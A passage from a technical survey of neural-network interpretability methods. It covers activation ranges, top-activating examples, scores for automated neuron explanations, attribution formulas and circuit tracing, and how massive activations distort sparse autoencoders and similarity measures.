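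Many of the lowest activations may not represent any concept. In 93 percent of units, the best description of the lowest group was a generic one such as "black or blue or grey", compared with 37 percent for the second-lowest group and 1 percent or less for the top three. In untrained networks, the same kind of description came up at every level, so the search returns such descriptions when activations are random. The generic descriptions had the best scores because colours cover large areas, so a high score doesn't mean that the unit has a specific meaning at that activation level.

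In a DenseNet161 layer without ReLU, 95 percent of the middle groups, around zero, had generic descriptions, compared with 5 percent at each end of the range. For units that can take negative values, a list of the highest activations would therefore leave out the negative end, where descriptions are also mostly specific. The same problem arises for gated neurons in language models.

### Activation ranges in language models

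Haider, Rizwan and colleagues looked for separate activation ranges in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B (*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2025). Their "neurons" are channels of the hidden state. For each channel, they collected the values on all texts with a given label, such as "sports" or "business" for news articles. The values for one label usually formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and different labels had different means.

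They assign a label c the range

from μ_c − 2.5σ_c to μ_c + 2.5σ_c

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's values on texts with that label. If the values are Gaussian, 98.8 percent of them lie in this range. Haider and colleagues then set a channel to zero only when its value was inside the range, and compared this with setting it to zero on every text. They did this in the second-to-last layer, for 50 percent of the channels in GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama. The table shows accuracy on the news articles.

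| Model | Values set to zero | Articles with the targeted label | Articles with other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 | all | 7.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-2 | only those in the range | 9.6% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | all | 6.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | only those in the range | 6.5% | 51.6% |

Zeroing the channels only when their activations fell within one range did nearly as much damage to the targeted label as always zeroing them, and less to the other labels and to Llama's general language ability. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the range restriction and to 12.8 without it. By another measure, however, the restriction did more damage to the other labels, as GPT-2's confidence in them fell by 22 percentage points with it and 16 without it.

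The intervention by Haider and colleagues suggests that labels often overlap substantially, although they describe the overlap as limited except in early layers. Each label's range is wide, extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side of its mean. If two labels have equal standard deviations and means two standard deviations apart, the first label's range contains 69 percent of the second label's values. This falls to 0.6 percent only when the means are five standard deviations apart. Llama's accuracy on the other labels fell by almost half, which would be surprising if the ranges hardly overlapped. Some of the intervention's advantage over zeroing every value is also expected, because it changes fewer values.

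The bell shape is weaker evidence about the highest activations than about ordinary ones. Haider and colleagues count a distribution as practically normal if its cumulative probability differs from a Gaussian's by at most 0.1, so a distribution can pass even if its highest few percent of values look nothing like a Gaussian tail.

For channel 1525 in Llama, "science and technology" articles with values near the mean were about microprocessors and similar subjects. Articles at the upper end of the range mixed technology with business, for example in a story about pricing plans for Wi-Fi access. The articles with the highest values were therefore less typical of the label than those near the mean. This comparison used only three articles per level, which is too few to establish a general pattern.

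### How the choice of texts changes the top examples

A list of top examples also depends on which texts are available. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the same BERT model sentences from four collections and recorded the final vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In three of the collections, the sentences with the highest values in coordinate 221 seemed to show a clear meaning, but the three meanings were unrelated. The top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages were about events on a particular date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

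To measure how often this happens, pairs of annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen for their high values or at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values in a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values in a random direction | 33 | 82% |
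| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

Random sentences rarely have these patterns, but random directions produced them as often as coordinates did. A clear pattern in a coordinate's top examples is therefore not evidence that the coordinate has a special role. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the arrangement of sentences in BERT's vector space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. In almost any direction, the most extreme sentences of a collection therefore tend to come from one small cluster and resemble one another, even if the direction has no consistent meaning elsewhere. The most distant 1 percent of the Quora sentences filled 48 percent of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in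 the lists for 56 of the 768 coordinates. However, the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10 percent.

Some coordinates have a consistent relationship with certain words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by a coordinate's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. It did for 23 to 30 percent of coordinate-word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. For about 1.6 percent of pairs, the trend went in the same direction in all four collections, which is far more than chance would produce. These trends appear across the entire range of values, so a list of ten top sentences can easily fail to show them.

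The result applies less directly to neurons in feed-forward blocks, because it concerns BERT's final coordinates, which are channels, and one would expect channels to behave like random directions. But feed-forward neurons still have the problem that their highest activations depend on which texts are in the collection. For example, the context neuron for Commonwealth English in GPT-2 small wasn't active on Gibson's calibration text, so no one could have learned about that role from its highest values there.

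### Scores for automatic explanations

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read a neuron's highest-activating passages and wrote an explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of other passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, pooled over the tokens of all passages. The test set combined top-activating passages with random ones.

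Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 400 of these neurons. GPT-4's average correlation was 0.160, and a correlation of that size corresponds to only about 2.6 percent of the variance. The average rank correlation, which gives extreme values no extra weight, was 0.083. According to Oikarinen and Weng, Bills and colleagues also found that, on random passages alone, most explanations scored close to zero when judged by how well their predictions could replace the true activations in the model.

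A mixture of top and random passages makes it possible to score well without identifying the right tokens. Chen separates two parts of the correlation:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean, and r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted passage means. η is the square root of the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and η̂ is the same for the predictions. A prediction that gives every token in a passage the passage's true mean has r_w = 0 and a total correlation of η. For the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score, although such a prediction doesn't distinguish between tokens in the same passage.

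That prediction requires knowing the true means, but a simpler rule also beats GPT-4. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five highest-activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 and beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 wasn't given this order, so it can't have used the shortcut, and Chen chose the rule after examining the data. Even so, the result shows that knowing which passages are at the top predicts activations better, by this score, than GPT-4's explanation of what those passages contain.

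GPT-4's predictions contain some information about individual tokens, with an average correlation within passages of 0.143. Using the averages in the formula, this within-passage correlation contributes about 0.13 of the total score of 0.16. The explanations therefore capture a real but small part of how the neurons' activations vary.

Explanations of sparse autoencoder latents, the units of a learned dictionary, score better. Chen tested 49 latents from GPT-2 small on ten passages each. Half of the passages had an activation at a random position, and the other half were chosen at random. Jev, a commercial model that rates predefined answers, achieved a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct achieved 0.194 and 0.019.

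How the examples are chosen also affects these scores. On short snippets centred on the activation peak, Jev's average for the same latents was 0.478, and 44 of the 49 scored higher than on the ordinary passages. Centring may not be the only reason, because the snippets were also shorter and had a different proportion of inactive text. The latents ranked fairly similarly on both sets, so the centred snippets seem to inflate the scores more than they change which latents look easy to explain.

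Another common test marks some tokens in a passage and asks a language model whether they fit the explanation. In the examples stored for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such units, the peak was in the middle of 91 percent of active snippets. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9 percent of the time, averaged over active and inactive snippets, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code. If the marks in inactive snippets were placed at random, the rule's accuracy would be 88 percent, still higher than the models'. There was little sign that the models relied on the middle position, but their accuracy alone is not good evidence that an explanation is correct.

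Chen cites two other 2026 studies that point to similar problems. Heap and colleagues found that automatic scores were also high for autoencoders trained on random transformers. This resembles the finding that random directions in BERT have top examples with clear patterns. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of texts and examples changed the scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

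### What the highest activations are good for

The highest activations account for little of the total impact in ResNet-50, but each matters more than an ordinary one. The top 15 images have on average 8.6 times the impact of a typical image, and about 19 times that of an image in the lower half of the range. The neuron is therefore more useful for explaining the network's behaviour on one of those 15 images than on most other images.

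La Rosa and colleagues found a similar concentration when they divided activations into five groups from lowest to highest, removed one group at a time, and counted how many of the network's predictions changed. Removing the lowest group changed 9.7 percent of predictions, and removing any one of the others changed 11.6 to 13.8 percent. Removing only the highest 0.5 percent of activations changed 12.9 percent, about as many as removing a much larger group lower in the range. But the lower groups also matter, so one can't dismiss them as noise.

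The highest activations are also often the easiest to interpret. Generic descriptions were almost absent from the top groups in ResNet18. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people could often understand a neuron's highest activations but soon had difficulty as they considered more of the range. The "again" neuron and channel 1525 in Llama are exceptions to this tendency.

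The accuracy of a label based on top examples also depends on how the activations are weighted. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 20 on 100 tokens about bridges and 1 on 900 unrelated tokens. Only 10 percent of the tokens that activate it are about bridges, but they supply 69 percent of its total activation. The label "bridges" therefore describes the neuron's strong responses well but is a poor predictor of when the neuron is active.

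The weak activations may still matter in combination. If ten neurons with the same output vector each have a value of 2, together they add the same vector to the residual stream as one such neuron with a value of 20, but none of the ten values would appear in a list of top examples.

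## How do attribution and dictionary methods treat outliers?

A list of top examples compares one neuron's values across many texts, while attribution methods score many internal values on one text by how much each contributes to an output, such as the gap between the scores of two possible next words. A value in the thousands can distort both the attribution scores and sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions.

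### Three attribution formulas

Let m be the output and v an internal value. The simplest score is activation times gradient:

A = v · ∂m/∂v

The gradient ∂m/∂v is the change in m per unit of v, measured in the model as it runs on the given text.

Attribution patching replaces v with its distance from a baseline v′, usually the value on a second, contrasting text:

A = (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

This estimates how much of m would disappear if one overwrote v with v′ and reran the model. Actually overwriting values takes a separate run for each one, but a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. When the baseline v′ is zero, attribution patching becomes activation times gradient.

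Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along the straight path from v′ to v:

A = (v − v′) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂v (at v′ + α(v − v′)) dα

If researchers directly change only v and let the rest of the model respond normally, the exact integral equals the change in m from overwriting v with v′. In practice, they approximate the integral by averaging the gradient over a few points, often ten.

### What the baseline decides

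Suppose that

output = 0.01a + 2b

where a is 1,000 on every input, and b is 1 on the current input but 0 on average. The output is 12.

| Baseline | Credit for a | Credit for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Mean over all inputs | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A second input with b = −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The output is linear in a and b, so the gradients are constant, and all three formulas agree if they use the same baseline. With the zero baseline, the attributions show what makes up the output of 12. With the mean baseline, they show why this input gives 12 when the average is 10, and with the second input as the baseline, they show why one text gives 12 and the other 8. A researcher who ranks attributions computed from the zero baseline will find a at the top on every input, although a never helps to tell two inputs apart.

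Massive activations resemble a constant in that replacing them with their mean leaves LLaMA2-7B's predictions intact. But setting them to zero does far more damage than removing one term from a sum would, because normalisation and attention depend on them. The gradient at the original input can fail to reflect this damage at all.

### Long steps and shared denominators

Activation times gradient can give an outlier too little credit when the activations are normalized. If a vector with two channels, v and 1, is divided by its length, the first channel becomes v/√(v² + 1), which is 0.99995 when v is 100. Setting v to zero would reduce this to 0, so v should get a credit of about 1. But the curve is almost flat at v = 100, with a gradient of about one in a million, so activation times gradient gives v a credit of only 0.0001.

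Integrated gradients does better only if the points are close enough together. With ten evenly spaced points, at v = 10, 20, …, 100, the credit is 0.012, because nearly all of the change happens below the first point. With 100 points, the credit is still only 0.51.

The second channel shares the same denominator. It is 0.01 when v is 100 and would be 1 if v were zero. Activation times gradient gives v a credit of −0.01 for this channel, although removing v would raise the channel by 0.99. It also gives the channel's own input value a credit of +0.01, so the two credits add up to zero instead of 0.01. The credits always add up to zero with a zero baseline, because rescaling the whole input leaves the normalised vector unchanged.

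The usual fix is to treat the denominator as a constant. The second channel then keeps its credit of 0.01, v gets none, and the credits add up correctly, but they leave out v's effect on every other channel.

Gated units cause the opposite error. If both sums in a gated unit equal x, its output is about x² for large x. At x = 10 the output is 100 and the gradient is 20, so activation times gradient attributes 10 × 20 = 200 to x, twice the correct amount.

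### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use an attribution method called RelP that corrects for both problems. They look for circuits, small sets of internal units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. For each neuron they compute

A = (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken in a replacement model

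The replacement model produces the same values as the original but has simpler gradients. It treats three things as constants: the denominator in RMSNorm, the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)) by which SiLU multiplies its input, and the attention weights. The rest of the model is linear, except for the product in each gated unit. RelP halves the gradient there, so in the example with x = 10 the gate and the up-projection each get a credit of 50. Arora and colleagues prove that the credits then add up to the output without integration.

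RelP therefore gives massive activations no credit for shrinking the other channels through the RMSNorm denominator or for attracting attention through the attention weights. It can credit them only for the content they pass on directly, which is small and nearly constant.

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the next verb has to agree with the subject. The output m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They selected circuits on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types and evaluated them on 40 others. In the evaluation, they ran the original model and set everything outside the circuit to its mean. They then calculated

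faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its mean. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the rest of the network without the circuit scores 0.

About 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons at each token came close to both values. Circuits made of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the blocks' output channels. With integrated gradients, sparse autoencoder latents gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but with RelP the difference disappeared. RelP also needed one backward pass instead of ten.

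The evidence for RelP is more mixed on a second benchmark, which scores circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as ordinary attribution patching with a contrasting input. Two versions of integrated gradients had average errors of 0.10 and 0.16, so averaging over more points did not help on this benchmark.

These tests give little evidence of how well RelP handles massive activations. With paired sentences, any value that is the same in both has v − v′ = 0, so its attribution is zero whatever the gradient is. Setting the remaining units to their means also preserves constant values that the model needs. But Arora and colleagues repeated the test without pairs, using a zero baseline to select neurons, and again found small circuits of neurons.

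### Neurons that appear in every circuit

A case study by Arora and colleagues again uses the zero baseline, this time on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept every neuron whose credit was at least 0.5 percent of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand, one in each of 12 layers, because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so they seemed to provide no information about the task.

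These neurons behave like *a* in the worked example. They were removed because they are constantly active, so the exclusion is not a rule for the first token. A mean baseline would have automatically given a truly constant neuron zero credit. It would also have kept the variation in a neuron that is always active but at varying levels, which removal by hand discards.

For the Dallas question, attribution left 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. Attribution therefore found neurons that affect the model's answer, although the researchers chose the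 23 by hand.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in 2025, handle this problem similarly. The method replaces feed-forward blocks with cross-layer transcoders, whose learned features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. It keeps attention weights and normalisation denominators fixed at their values on the prompt. Each feature's pre-activation is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens, constants and error terms, so no half rule is needed. The error terms represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce. Neuron circuits have no error terms, but they must divide the credit for each gated product.

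According to Arora and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons selected by an activation threshold, but not by gradient-based attribution. That comparison probably puts neurons at a disadvantage, because a threshold keeps neurons that are high on every input and can miss neurons whose moderate activations have a large effect.

### What fixed denominators hide

Some components affect a model's predictions by changing the denominator in normalization. The entropy neurons described earlier lower a model's confidence by making its final vector longer. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports latents with the same role in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the direction of one such latent changed prediction entropy much more than removing random directions did, and the effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the RMSNorm scale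 fixed.

A method that always fixes the denominator would therefore underestimate these latents. This matters a great deal when explaining why the model gives its answer such a high probability, but little when explaining which of two verbs it scores higher, since the denominator scales all scores together and doesn't change their order.

### How outliers distort a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has the same form as the transcoder described earlier, but it learns to reconstruct its own input x as x̂. Training minimises the squared length of x − x̂, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. In LLaMA2-7B, an error of 1 percent on the massive activation of 2,622 adds 687 to the squared error. If the other 4,095 channels all had the median size of 0.2, reconstructing them as zero would add only 164.

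Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the result in ten models. In the middle layers, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most. They trace this dominance to massive activations. If w is this direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share divides into

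total = w · (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) · (unexplained share elsewhere)

The autoencoder reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies in the other directions. If the dominant direction holds a fraction w of the total variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Nearly all of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another lies outside that direction, so the reported score is a very poor measure of whether the dictionary captures token-level content.

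The dominant direction also makes the most important latents unreliable across training seeds. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for a latent with a similar direction in a dictionary trained from another random seed. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, depending on the model. Among 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have no match.

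This happens because several latents can together rebuild one direction. Suppose the vector to be rebuilt is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can rebuild it with an activation of 10. Two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) can also rebuild it, each with an activation of 10, because their second components cancel. Many other pairs work equally well, and each training run may produce a different one. Removing the first latent of this pair leaves (5, −8.7), which has a large second component that the original vector didn't have.

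Two experiments support this account. Removing only the part of a top latent that lies outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 percent of the average damage in four models, as one would expect if the damage came from broken cancellation. Penalising the sum of the activations raised the share of GPT-2's top latents that had a match from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. In the example above, this penalty favours the single latent because its total activation is 10 rather than 20.

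A high ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents something the model uses. This problem mainly affects the top-ranked latents. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a slight positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19.

### Dropping, rescaling or setting aside the outliers

Dictionary builders deal with massive activations in several ways, and the table gives the effects that Delisle and Tan measured. "Error ratio" means the unexplained share outside the dominant direction divided by the total unexplained share, so a ratio of 1 means that excluding the dominant direction would not change the reported score.

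| Treatment | Model or dictionary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the first position | Llama-3.1-8B | dominant direction's share of variance falls from 97% to 3% |
| Leave out the first position | Qwen-2.5-7B | share stays at 99.7% |
| Centre and normalise each token | OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | error ratio of 1.03, against 10.9 on the original scale |
| Leave out tokens with extreme norms | Qwen Scope | error ratio falls from 92–220 to about 1.03 |
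| Set the dominant direction aside and add it back later | Qwen-2.5-7B | error outside it falls by 33.9% |

Leaving out the first position works only if the massive activations occur mainly there. In Qwen-2.5-7B, enough of them occur at other positions that leaving out the first changes almost nothing.

Filtering activations by their norm, or vector length, avoids this problem. Qwen Scope, which describes a set of released dictionaries, reports removing activations with extreme norms during training but doesn't specify a cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and each removed about 0.8 percent of the activations in the early and middle layers they tested. The choice of cutoff hardly matters in those layers, apparently because few tokens have norms between the ordinary and the extreme. But a dictionary trained this way hasn't been trained on the removed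 tokens, so one can't rely on its latents for them.

Rescaling all the data by one number does not shrink outliers relative to other values. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) normalises the activations by their mean and standard deviation during training, then folds both into the dictionary's weights. If the standard deviation is a single number for the whole dataset, a value 1,000 times the typical one remains 1,000 times the typical one. Normalising each token separately, as RMSNorm does, removes differences in length between activation vectors. Whitening also evens out the variance of the principal directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4 percent but increased the total error to 2.4 times its usual value.

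In the last treatment in the table, which is their own, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the component back before the language model continues. In the models whose top latents had been less reproducible than average, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary autoencoders in three models had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions that overlapped with the dominant one. Subtracting the dominant component frees these latents for other content.

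The benefit for interpretation is smaller than one would expect from these numbers. Automatic explanations of the top latents predicted the latents' activations better in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers used 20 latents to classify texts by subject or sentiment, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. For an existing dictionary, one can get most of the gain in reproducibility by ranking only the latents that don't overlap with the dominant direction, which excludes at most 4 percent of all latents.

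### Latents that respond to length

Even without massive activations, a token with a long vector can activate many latents. A latent's pre-activation is a dot product, so doubling the vector's length doubles every latent's pre-activation, apart from constant terms. The next block normalises the vector first, so its computation depends mostly on the vector's direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, exchanging directions between random pairs of tokens changed the predictions 219 times as much as exchanging lengths.

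They replace the dot product with

score = e^β · |x|^a · cos(x, w) + b

where x is the activation after centring, w is the latent's input direction, and training chooses a and β. With a = 1 this is essentially the usual dot product, and with a = 0 length has no effect. Training settled on 0.26 when all latents shared one exponent. When each latent had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

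The ordinary dictionary had 55,789 latents with no counterpart in the new one. These latents produced 86 percent of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, compared with the 25 percent expected if length didn't matter. Naihin and Stambler also tested how well the single best latent could classify texts on eight tasks. Average accuracy rose from 66.7 percent with the ordinary score to 81.3 percent with the new one. Changing the loss so that long and short vectors had equal influence on training closed at most 6.8 percent of this gap, so the problem lies mainly in how the dictionary selects which latents are active.

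This is good evidence that a latent's high value can reflect the length of the whole vector. It doesn't show that most latents in the ordinary dictionary are meaningless, because a language model judged about a fifth of the latents interpretable in both dictionaries. The ordinary score was also better at detecting sentiment, and the new score's advantage disappeared in deep layers of models with LayerNorm. The result mostly concerns ordinary differences in length, because a quarter of all tokens is far more than the few with massive activations. A score based on direction also can't completely remove a massive activation's influence, since the massive activation largely determines the direction of its token's vector.

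### Latents that fire on most tokens

Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens but are rarely extreme. Researchers call them dense, and some have tried to suppress them as training artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether they are artefacts by removing the directions of all dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and training a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder formed hardly any dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents formed as usual. The activations themselves therefore seem to contain signals present on many tokens.

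Dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions, one for each sign of the same quantity. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. In layer 25, about 20 percent of the dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair mostly reconstructs the first principal component. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that every training run of their dictionaries for the same model produced two latents closely aligned with that direction.

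A few dense latents in the middle layers seem to mean different things in different texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues strengthened one latent in such a pair and asked a language model which latent's examples the new continuation resembled. The answer was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. If this interpretation is right, a high value in such a latent indicates which of the current topics is active, and no fixed label could describe the latent.

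Firing on many tokens is therefore a poor reason to discard a unit. However, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Similarity scores and attention weights

Outliers distorted simpler measurements before sparse autoencoders became common. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate the cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors. Suppose two vectors have 767 channels of size 1 with unrelated signs and one more channel that equals 50 in both. Their cosine similarity is about 2,500/3,267, or 0.77, even though the other 767 channels are unrelated. If the large channel is 50 for every token, subtracting the mean brings the similarity back to about zero. If it varies widely across tokens, one also has to rescale it.

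Attention weights can mislead in a similar way. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that high weights can fall on tokens with small value vectors. In the median GPT-2 medium head described earlier, the beginning-of-text marker's vector is 19 times shorter than those of other tokens. If such a head places 90 percent of its attention on the marker and 10 percent on one other token, the marker contributes less than half as much as the other token.

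But removing the marker could still change the output drastically, because the attention weights must add up to 1. The other token would receive all of the attention, making its contribution ten times as large. Like the denominator in RMSNorm, the marker mainly scales the contributions of everything else.

### Keeping an outlier in the model but out of the ranking

A constant outlier can be left out of a comparison between inputs because it contributes nothing to the difference, but it usually has to stay in the running model, which may fail without it. Delisle and Tan's method removes the dominant direction from the autoencoder's input and restores it in the language model. Mean ablation has a similar advantage over setting values to zero, because it keeps a constant outlier in place.

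This solution is less reliable when an outlier changes its location. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop has massive activations, but its position differs between texts. Suppose a channel is 1,000 at a given position in 10 percent of texts and near zero in the rest. The mean is then about 100, which the model never produces there. Two contrasting prompts with the full stop in different places cause a similar problem, because v − v′ is close to 1,000 and a gradient measured at one end poorly predicts the effect of such a large change. Only a few values per text are this large, so researchers can overwrite each one and run the model again.
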